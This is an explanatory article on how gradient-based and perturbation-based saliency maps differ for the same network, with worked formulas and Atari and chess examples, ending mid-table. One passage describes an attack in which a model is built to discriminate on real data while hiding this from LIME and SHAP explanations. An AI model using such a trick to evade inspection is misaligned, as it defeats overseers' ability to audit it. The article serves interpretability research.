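# Perturbation-based and gradient-based saliency: whether they mark different input regions of the same model, and what this means for oversight

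## What is a saliency map, and why is it used to check learned policies?

A saliency map scores each part of a model's input by how much it matters to one of the model's outputs. When the input is an image, the parts are usually pixels, and people overlay the scores on the image as a heat map. Researchers use these maps because neural networks are otherwise hard to interpret. A network consists of long chains of arithmetic on learned numbers, called weights, and no weight has a label such as "ball" or "road".

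The two main families of saliency methods are gradient-based and perturbation-based. Gradient-based methods take derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input, while perturbation-based methods alter or remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Whether the two mark roughly the same input regions for the same model matters because people use these maps to judge whether a system that performs well does so for good reasons.

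### Policies, logits and value estimates

A neural network takes a numerical input, such as an encoded image, a text or a list of sensor readings, and returns a list of scores. An image classifier, for example, returns one score for each class. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a network that takes p input features and returns C scores. A saliency map for one of those scores is a list of p relevance values, one per feature.

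A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In deep reinforcement learning, the function is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward. Some policies return a single action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) explains that others return a probability for every action.

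Most saliency experiments on such agents use old Atari video games. Pong, a table-tennis game with a ball, two paddles and two displayed scores, is about the simplest. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) shrank each frame to 80 by 80 grey pixels, so the agent receives 6,400 numbers at each step and outputs one number for each possible action.

Those output numbers are logits, the raw scores that a network gives to actions or classes before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If z is the list of logits, the probability of action a is

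$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A saliency map of an action's probability can mark regions that affect only the logits of other actions. For example, if the logits for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit for "down" falls to −1, the probability of "up" rises to 0.84, even though its own logit is unchanged. Partly for this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw class scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Greydanus and colleagues also found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

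Many agents also output a value estimate, which predicts the future reward the agent will collect from the present state. In the agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied, one network produces both the action scores and the value estimate. Researchers call the part that scores actions the actor and the part that predicts reward the critic. Each has its own saliency map, and the two maps need not match.

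For example, in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained an agent to play the racing game Enduro. One stream of its network estimated the value of the state, and another estimated the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state. The saliency map for the value stream was bright on the road, on the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The map for the advantage stream was nearly blank on an open road, where steering hardly matters, and bright when a car was directly ahead.

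Other agents do not output state value and action advantage separately. A deep Q-network (DQN) has one output per action, the Q-value, which is the sum of the two. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best action, while the average state value was about 15. A saliency map of a Q-value may therefore mostly reflect how promising the situation is, and only faintly why the agent chose one action over another. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that researchers often ignore this ambiguity. They tested five perturbation methods and found that performance differed considerably depending on whether they measured state values or action values.

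### High reward for the wrong reasons

A high game score shows that a policy works under the test conditions, but not what the policy depends on. A policy that depends on an incidental feature of the test may fail when that feature is absent.

Greydanus and colleagues built such a case on purpose. They trained agents to copy a strong expert agent at Atari games, and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. Every agent reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. They could tell them apart with perturbation maps, which highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that had real hints.

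They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching plain video, 48.4% picked the agent that used the hints and 35.5% picked the control. After watching video with saliency maps, 25.8% picked the agent that used the hints and 58.1% picked the control. The sample is small, and a cue planted in a known place is about the easiest test of a saliency map. Still, people who propose saliency maps for oversight have this use in mind.

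Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) give a less artificial example in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with four algorithms on Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Late in training, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for two of the algorithms (DQN and a variant of it) and about 20% for the other two. Changing the colour of the bricks eliminated nearly all of the first pair's reward but barely affected the second pair's. They measured saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. Gradient and perturbation maps also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

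Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied Pong agents with high scores and sensible-looking importance maps. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents could no longer even catch the ball. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, and the agents had learned to use its height as a stand-in for the ball's height. The maps had marked the ball and both paddles. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, write that this "lures external viewers" into thinking the agent takes in everything relevant. Although the maps included the opponent's paddle, they didn't show how the agents used it.

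Researchers have often interpreted saliency maps without running a follow-up experiment to test the interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps. Citing that survey, Beylier and colleagues report that 7% of such claims were verified experimentally.

### From image classifiers to game-playing agents

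For one Pong frame and the logit for "up", a gradient-based method computes how fast the logit would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. A perturbation-based method blurs or covers the ball, runs the network again and records how much the logit changed.

Both ideas entered deep image classification within a few weeks of each other. In November 2013, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In one photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". In December, Simonyan and colleagues published the gradient version, which ranks pixels by the size of the derivative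 of the class score with respect to each pixel and needs only one backward pass. They noted that a similar technique had been used earlier in Bayesian classification.

Researchers next applied saliency maps to game-playing agents, at first using only the gradient method. Wang and colleagues used Simonyan's method for their Enduro maps, which they posted in late 2015 and presented at a conference in 2016. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) also used it in *Graying the black box* to see which pixels most affected a DQN's value prediction. Researchers call these Jacobian maps, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs.

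In 2018 Greydanus and colleagues proposed blurring small patches of the frame instead, citing the "generally poor quality of Jacobian saliency". By quality they meant mainly how easily a person can interpret the map. This is separate from accuracy, since a messy scatter of dots can correctly show what changes the output and a tidy map may be wrong. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) made a similar judgement in a study of simulated robot arms. It compared two gradient methods with occlusion (covering parts of the image) and preferred occlusion because it "subjectively works best overall".

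Another advantage of perturbation, which Huber and colleagues stress, is that it needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model without access to its internals.

Researchers divide saliency methods into families differently. Greydanus et al. use two families. LRP is often hard to classify because it runs backward through the network, as a gradient does, but has its own rules for dividing the score. Huber et al. and Beylier et al. count it as a third family, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) also lists it separately, whereas *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) groups it with the gradient methods. Saulières instead counts attention mechanisms, which are modules inside the network that weight parts of the image, as the third family. That survey covers 32 works on saliency for agents, with 15 under attention, 10 under perturbation and 7 under gradients.

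*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has a different third group, methods that fit a simple linear model around one input. LIME, a popular method, belongs to this group, but it gets its data by perturbing the input, so *Playing the network backward* and *Saliency Maps* list it under perturbation. These differences are mostly in labelling and do little harm if a comparison names its exact methods. However, a result about "gradient-based" maps in one paper may not cover the same methods as in another.

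### Same network, same input, same output

The question can now take a precise form. Fix one network, one input and one output. Compute a gradient-based map G and a perturbation-based map P. The top-k set of a map is the set of the k input parts with the highest scores. The overlap is the share of one map's top-k set that is also in the other's:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k(G) \cap T_k(P)|}{k}$$

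The overlap ranges from 0, when the two sets share no regions, to 1, when they are identical. If, on a Pong frame with k = 2, G ranks the ball and the agent's own paddle highest while P ranks the ball and the opponent's paddle highest, the overlap is 0.5. If the overlap is 0, a reviewer who sees only one map misses every region that the other ranks at the top. *Saliency Maps* points out that no ground truth exists for these explanations, so the reviewer also could not look up which map was right.

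What counts as a high or low overlap depends on the units. Pong has five objects, and two random picks of two objects share 40% on average, so the 0.5 in the example is barely above luck. Random picks are also completely disjoint 30% of the time. Pixels are another matter. The top 5% of a frame with 6,400 pixels is 320 pixels, and two random sets of that size would share 16 of them on average, an overlap of 0.05. They would almost never share none. (Real maps come in clumps, which makes an empty intersection easier to get by accident.)

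Pixel counts can also exaggerate the disagreement between two maps. If one map marks the edge of the ball and the other marks a soft patch just beside it, the pixel overlap may be close to zero even though both maps indicate the ball. Beylier and colleagues avoid this by adding up the saliency within each object before comparing maps, which requires deciding beforehand what the objects are.

It is easy to compare saliency maps of different outputs without noticing. Zahavy and colleagues mapped a value prediction, while Greydanus and colleagues made actor maps that combine the changes in all the logits. Even the gradient of a single logit is therefore not an exact counterpart to those actor maps. When two published maps of the same game differ, part of the difference may come from the choice of output or from the agents being different networks.

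## How does each family compute importance?

Every method below starts from a trained network f, one input x made of d parts, and one output f(x), such as a logit or a value estimate. Nearly all the computation consists of forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs an input through the network to get the output. A backward pass starts at an output and applies the chain rule layer by layer to get the derivative of that output with respect to every input number at once. Training also uses backward passes, but takes derivatives with respect to the weights instead of the input.

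Gradient-based methods need backward passes, so they require access to the network's weights, and every step between input and output must be differentiable. Perturbation-based methods need only forward passes.

### Gradient-based methods

Simonyan and colleagues justify the plain gradient by starting from a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image x⁰ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

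$$f(x) \approx f(x^0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^0), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x^0}$$

The saliency score of pixel i is the absolute value of w_i. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute values. The approximation is reliable only for very small changes in brightness, not for large ones such as those that would make the ball disappear.

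A common variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is what pixel i adds to the score, while the weight alone is what the pixel would add per unit of brightness. The multiplication takes negligible extra computation, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two side effects. First, pixels with the value zero always get a score of zero. If zero encodes black and a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball. Second, the maps look crisper than plain gradient maps, but some of that crispness comes from the photograph, because an edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient map has none.

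The black ball is missing because multiplying by the pixel value implicitly treats black as the state in which a pixel contributes nothing. Researchers call the value or image that stands for absent information a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that assigning credit always involves a baseline, because people who blame an outcome on a cause are comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

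Their method, integrated gradients, makes the baseline explicit. The user picks a baseline image x′, often a black one, and creates a series of images on the straight line from x′ to x. With a black baseline, these are copies of the input that go from fully dark to full brightness. The user then computes the gradient at each copy, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values:

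$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Averaging gradients along the path deals with saturation. An output may rise steeply while the image is still dim and then level off, so the gradient at the original image is close to zero even though the pixels matter. The average includes the larger gradients from the steep part.

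Integrated gradients also have a property that plain gradients lack, called completeness, which means that the pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over pixels of the derivative times (x_i − x_i′), and integrating that rate gives the total change. For example, if the logit for "up" is 3.0 on a Pong frame and 0.5 on a black frame, the pixel scores sum to 2.5.

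In practice, users approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, then check that the attributions add up to the total completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. If the sum is too far off, users add steps.

Completeness fixes the total but not how it splits between the inputs, which depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, where two baselines produce different scores, each correct for its own comparison. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), they give the first input 0 and the second input 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

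Integrated gradients use only derivatives of f, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same map, even if their layers are arranged differently. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this is not true of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Beylier and colleagues used on Breakout agents.

SmoothGrad addresses another problem. Plain gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small for people to notice. They moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to it. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

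$$\text{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad adds noise to copies of the input, but it belongs to the gradient family because it records the derivative at each copy rather than the change in the output. In the original experiments on photographs, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range looked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Similar settings remain common. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5 to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

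The evidence for those numbers comes from people looking at maps. Smilkov and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the speckle is real, meaning that scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. It is clearer what SmoothGrad computes than whether it is an improvement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy inputs. This does not hold for averages of absolute values, which the survey's own formula for SmoothGrad uses.

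Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. The user runs the image forward, keeps the feature maps A¹, A² and so on of the last convolutional layer, and runs the backward pass only as far as that layer. The average derivative over a feature map becomes its weight, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

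$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here Z is the number of cells in the grid. The user then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

A Grad-CAM map has the same resolution as the last convolutional layer. In the two classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, that layer has 14 by 14 cells. The Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues have four convolutional layers that each halve the width and height, so an 80 by 80 frame shrinks to 5 by 5 cells. Grad-CAM on such an agent would give 25 scores, one for every 16 by 16 block of pixels, which is too coarse to separate a ball from a paddle it is about to hit.

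Grad-CAM also has less theory behind it than integrated gradients. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) writes that the only justification for the averaging step is that it works in practice. A later variant, HiResCAM, drops the step because, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, averaging can produce maps that do not reflect the network's prediction.

### Perturbation-based methods

The simplest perturbation method is the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus. For each position p of the square, the score is the drop in the output:

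$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ replaced})$$

A score is positive if the covered patch supported the output and negative if the patch counted against it. The method measures actual changes in the output rather than approximating them. However, as Bau notes, it takes hundreds of runs per image, and the patch's shape and fill are arbitrary.

The filling can also add information. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that makes a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They therefore blurred a region instead of covering it. For a frame I_t and a location (i, j), the altered frame is

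$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t, \sigma_A) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A(I_t, σ_A) is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels. M(i, j) is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that peaks at (i, j) and fades as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The result is the original frame with a soft blurry spot. When the spot falls on the ball in Pong, it smears the ball without deleting it, which makes the policy less certain where the ball is.

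The saliency score for that location is half the squared change in the logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here π_u is the list of logits, I_{1:t} is the sequence of frames so far, and I′_{1:t} is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred at the spot. If the blur moves the logits for "up", "down" and "stay" from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.4, 1.2 and 0, the score is ½(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2. The score for the value estimate is half its squared change. Greydanus and colleagues computed scores at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the frame.

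Squaring removes the sign from this score, so the maps do not distinguish regions that support the chosen action from regions that count against it. The agents also have memory, so blurring only the latest frame does not remove what they retained from earlier frames. A low score for the ball may therefore mean that the agent has already computed the ball's path.

Greydanus and colleagues also relate their method to gradients by noting that the change in the logits approximates a directional derivative, which is the rate at which the logits change as the frame moves in one direction, here towards its blurred version. The plain gradient covers every direction, including patterns of scattered pixel changes that no game would produce. They hypothesise that restricting the direction makes their maps easier to interpret.

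A bigger complication is that the score adds up changes in all the logits. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position where the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two black pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier perturbation methods marked it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse, which lowers the Q-values of all moves. These methods also marked a black pawn whose removal only made a different move more attractive.

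Their method, SARFA, keeps the perturbation and changes the score. (The name stands for "specific and relevant feature attribution".) It applies the softmax to Q-values instead of logits and measures how much the resulting share P of the chosen action â falls when the state changes from s to s′:

$$\Delta p = P(s, \hat a) - P(s', \hat a)$$

This is specificity. If all Q-values fall by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the Q-values of the others before and after the change, and measures the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. It converts D into K = 1/(1 + D), which runs from 1 (the other actions kept their relative standing) down towards 0. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of the two:

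$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low when either of its parts is low, so a feature scores high only if changing it lowers the chosen action's value but barely changes the other actions' values relative to one another.

The table compares the two saliency scores on three invented perturbations. Before each perturbation, the agent's outputs are 2 for "up", 1 for "down" and 0 for "stay", and it chooses "up". These numbers serve as logits for the first score and as Q-values for SARFA.

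| Effect of the perturbation | New scores (up, down, stay) | Half the squared change | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only "up" falls | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| "Up" stays, the others move apart | 2, −1, 2 | 4.0 | 0.26 |

Half the squared change is largest for the perturbation that does not change the score of "up", while SARFA is largest for the one that affects only "up". The first measures influence on the whole list of outputs and the second measures influence on one choice, so neither is wrong. When a perturbation makes the chosen action more likely, however, Δp is negative and SARFA's harmonic mean no longer makes sense. Puri and colleagues give no rule for that case.

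In a test, 40 chess players solved 72% of a set of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, and 41% with maps scored like those of Greydanus and colleagues. The SARFA maps helped people find good moves, but this result doesn't establish whether the maps describe what the engine relied on.

All of these methods alter one region at a time, so they can miss redundancy. If two regions carry the same information, removing only one of them barely changes the model's output. Three other methods hide many parts at once.

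RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018, covers the image with many random masks. If z_i is 1 when a mask leaves pixel i visible and 0 when it hides it, and p is the chance that a pixel is visible, the score over N masks is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{f(x \text{ under mask } n)\; z_i^{(n)}}{p}$$

The importance score for pixel i is roughly the average output over the masks that left it visible. A pixel with no effect scores the average output over all masks rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels' scores are meaningful.

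LIME divides the image into segments, hides random sets of them, and records the network's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from the set of visible segments. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and a penalty keeps the model simple. Each segment's coefficient is its saliency score. These scores describe the linear model, so they reflect the network only as well as the linear model fits it.

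SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present and the baseline replaces the rest. The Shapley value of part i is the average change in v when i joins the parts already there, over all orders in which the d parts could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

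Occlusion computes only one of the terms in a Shapley value, the one in which every other part is present. Shapley values, like integrated gradients, add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d sets. That is easy for the five objects in Pong, which have 32 sets, and out of the question for 6,400 pixels. KernelSHAP gets around this by fitting a linear model to sampled masks, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every mask. A mask that leaves m of d parts visible has the weight

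$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\, m\,(d-m)}$$

With five objects, each mask that shows one or four of them has a weight of 0.2, and each mask that shows two or three has a weight of about 0.07. The fit must match the outputs for the full and the empty image exactly. LIME's own weights do not give Shapley values, so the two methods can score the same segments differently even with the same masks.

### What one frame costs

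For one 80 by 80 frame, the plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass and gives 6,400 scores, one per pixel. The blur method with 5-pixel steps has 16 positions along each side, so it gives 256 scores. It takes 257 forward passes, one for each blurred frame and one for the clean frame. Scoring every pixel this way would take 6,401 passes.

| Method | Access needed | Scores for one frame | Passes |
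|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | Weights | 6,400 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | Weights | 6,400 | 20 to 300 of each |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | Weights | 6,400 | 50 of each |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and a convolutional layer | 25 | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Blur method, 5-pixel steps | Logits or value estimate | 256 | 257 forward |
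| SARFA with the same blur | Q-values of all actions | 256 | 257 forward |
| RISE | One output | 6,400 | 1 forward per mask |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | One output | 1 per segment | 1 forward per mask |
| Exact Shapley values, five objects | One output | 5 | 32 forward |

A backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, so the blur method takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as the plain gradient. Greydanus and colleagues examined three episodes of 2,000 frames for each game. At 257 passes a frame, that is about 1.5 million forward passes per game. This is practical for a small network, especially since the passes are independent and many can run in parallel. For a very large model, the blur method may be impractical.

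The gap in compute narrows when a reviewer wants maps of several outputs. Each forward pass returns all the logits and the value estimate, so the same 257 passes produce a blur map for every output. A gradient method needs one backward pass per output, or seven for an agent with six actions and a value estimate.

The access a method needs to the model can matter more than the compute it uses. Stockfish, for example, is not fully differentiable, so gradient methods do not apply to it, whereas SARFA needs only Stockfish's evaluations of the legal moves.

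### Choices behind every map

Each of these methods leaves decisions to the user, and two people who run "the same" method can get different maps.

The baseline is probably the most important choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is necessary because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, traces of it would show up in the map. For object classifiers, black images and images of random noise usually meet both conditions. A suitable baseline is harder to find for policies. A Pong agent still produces logits for a black frame, and there is no reason why they should be neutral between the actions.

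Perturbation methods also have baselines, although their users seldom call them that. The grey square, the blurred copy of the frame and the empty chess square all stand in for missing information. The choice of baseline also limits what a map can show. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that a method that only removes pieces cannot reveal that an empty square was important.

Patch size sets the resolution. Scaled to 1 at its centre, the mask used by Greydanus and colleagues has a value of 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away. Neighbouring blurs therefore overlap heavily, and a small object produces a halo of high scores around it. A smaller patch gives a finer map but may remove too little of a large object to change the output. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad similarly gives a steadier map, but the map covers a wider neighbourhood around the input and reflects the input itself less.

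The top-k sets of two maps can also differ solely because the methods treat signs differently. The plain gradient is positive where brightening a pixel raises the output, so its sign doesn't show whether the pixel is evidence for the output. Smilkov and colleagues explain that a ball classifier would have a negative gradient on a dark ball against a bright background and a positive one on a white ball against a dark background. They found absolute values clearer for photographs, and signed values useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Occlusion scores have a sign, the scores of Greydanus and colleagues do not, and Grad-CAM discards negative values.

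The two families' maps can also differ because they were computed for different outputs. A fair comparison would use the same logit for both, taking its gradient for the gradient-based method and measuring its change under perturbation for the perturbation-based one.

Researchers also choose how to display the map. Some pixels have gradients so much larger than the rest that, without correction, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which leaves most of the ranking intact but changes what a viewer notices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report all such choices, including random seeds for sampling-based methods.

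### Why removing parts can produce unfamiliar inputs

Training puts few constraints on how a network behaves on off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those it was trained on. Covering part of a photograph with a flat grey square can produce such an input, as can removing the agent's paddle from a Pong frame or a king from a chess position. If the output then changes, the altered part may have been important, or the network may only be reacting to an unusual input. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about tests that alter pixels, and the change in output alone does not show which explanation is right.

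The problem is worse when parts of the input depend on each other. If two inputs were always equal in training, such as two displays of the same score, hiding one creates a combination that never occurred, even though each value is ordinary on its own. Methods that hide many parts at once, such as RISE, LIME and SHAP, create many such combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. They showed that someone can build a model that discriminates on real data but not on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

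Several remedies are meant to keep the altered input realistic. Blurring is a mild one, since it adds no hard edges. Puri and colleagues never remove a king in chess, but they warn that their method could still remove the paddle in Pong. A more thorough approach uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible content, such as the background behind a missing object. The map then depends on the second model too, so someone has to check that model as well.

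Gradient methods can also depend on how the network responds to unrealistic inputs. The plain gradient evaluates the network only at the real input, but it describes tiny pixel changes in directions that may never occur in practice. SmoothGrad evaluates the network on noisy frames, and integrated gradients with a black baseline evaluate it on copies of the frame at every brightness from black to normal. An agent that has only played at normal brightness has never seen the dimmed frames, but their gradients still count towards its map.

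## Why can two methods mark different regions of the same network?

A plain gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in one part of the input. Removal measures how it would respond to the loss of that part. Both are facts about the network, and they can rank the parts differently even when both are computed correctly.

Calculus links the two. If the baseline is zero and the other inputs stay fixed, the effect of removing part i is

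$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = \int_0^{x_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t)\, dt$$

where t runs through the values of part i from zero to its actual value. The integral equals x_i times the average slope over that range. The plain gradient is only the slope at the end of the range, and it leaves out the factor x_i. Small functions show what each of these differences can do to a map.

### Three small cases

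The two methods can disagree even on a linear function. For f = 5a + b at a = 0.1 and b = 2, the gradient is (5, 1), so a ranks first. Removing a lowers the output by 0.5 and removing b lowers it by 2, so b ranks first. With k = 1, the overlap is zero. The rankings differ because a has a large weight but a small value, and the gradient doesn't depend on the value. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both give (0.5, 2), the same as the removal scores.

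The gradient ranking depends on the choice of units, and the removal ranking depends on the choice of baseline, the value that stands for an absent input. Suppose a is a distance in metres. Recording it in centimetres changes its value to 10 and its weight to 0.05. The gradient becomes (0.05, 1) and b now ranks first, although no prediction has changed. The removal scores are still 0.5 and 2. But if the baseline for b is 1.8 rather than zero, removing b lowers the output by only 0.2, and a ranks first. Pixels all share one unit, so maps of images avoid the problem with units, but removal maps still depend on the baseline.

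**Saturation.** Take f = min(a, 1) + 0.2b at a = 3 and b = 0.1, where the output is 1.02. The first term is flat once a exceeds 1, so the gradient is (0, 0.2) and ranks b first. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting b to zero lowers it by only 0.02, so removal ranks a first. Gradient times input does not resolve the disagreement this time, because it multiplies a by a derivative of zero.

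Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(a, 1), written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a), as an example against plain gradients. ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) works through the same function with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient and gradient times input both give a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a violation of a basic requirement they call sensitivity, which says that a feature should get a nonzero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

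Integrated gradients meet the requirement. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 0.1), the derivative with respect to a is 1 over the first third and 0 afterwards, so its average is ⅓. Multiplying this by 3, the change in a, gives a score of 1, the same score as removing a.

Saturation can also be partial. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output is 0.993 above its baseline value but the gradient is only 0.034.

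SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, helps only if the noise moves some copies into the range where the output changes with a. With a standard deviation of 2, two-thirds of a's value, about 16% of the copies have a below 1, so SmoothGrad's score for a is 0.16, still less than the 0.2 for b.

A mild perturbation can also miss an input whose effect has saturated. Halving a to 1.5 does not change the output, while halving b lowers it by 0.01, so b ranks first, as it does with the gradient. The blur used by Greydanus and colleagues also removes only part of the input, so the same could happen there. If a network's response to the ball in Pong levels off at half the ball's normal brightness, a blur that dims the ball by a third would give the ball a score near zero, even if the network could not play without it.

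Saturation does not change the ranking of inputs when it shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor. This happens, for example, when an agent with two actions is almost certain of one, which makes the gradient of that action's probability tiny everywhere.

**Redundancy.** Take f = min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1. The sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so small changes to either input don't affect the output and the gradient is (0, 0). Removing either input also leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Gradient methods and methods that remove one input at a time therefore both give each input a score of zero, even though removing both inputs lowers the output to 0.

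*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this function to argue that both families underestimate inputs whose effect has saturated. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and passes those differences backward in place of derivatives. With zeros as the reference, it gives each input 0.5. Integrated gradients also give each input 0.5, because the output rises over the first half of the path and is flat over the second. Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because whichever input is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

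| Case | Gradient | Gradient times input | Single removals | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (5, 1) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
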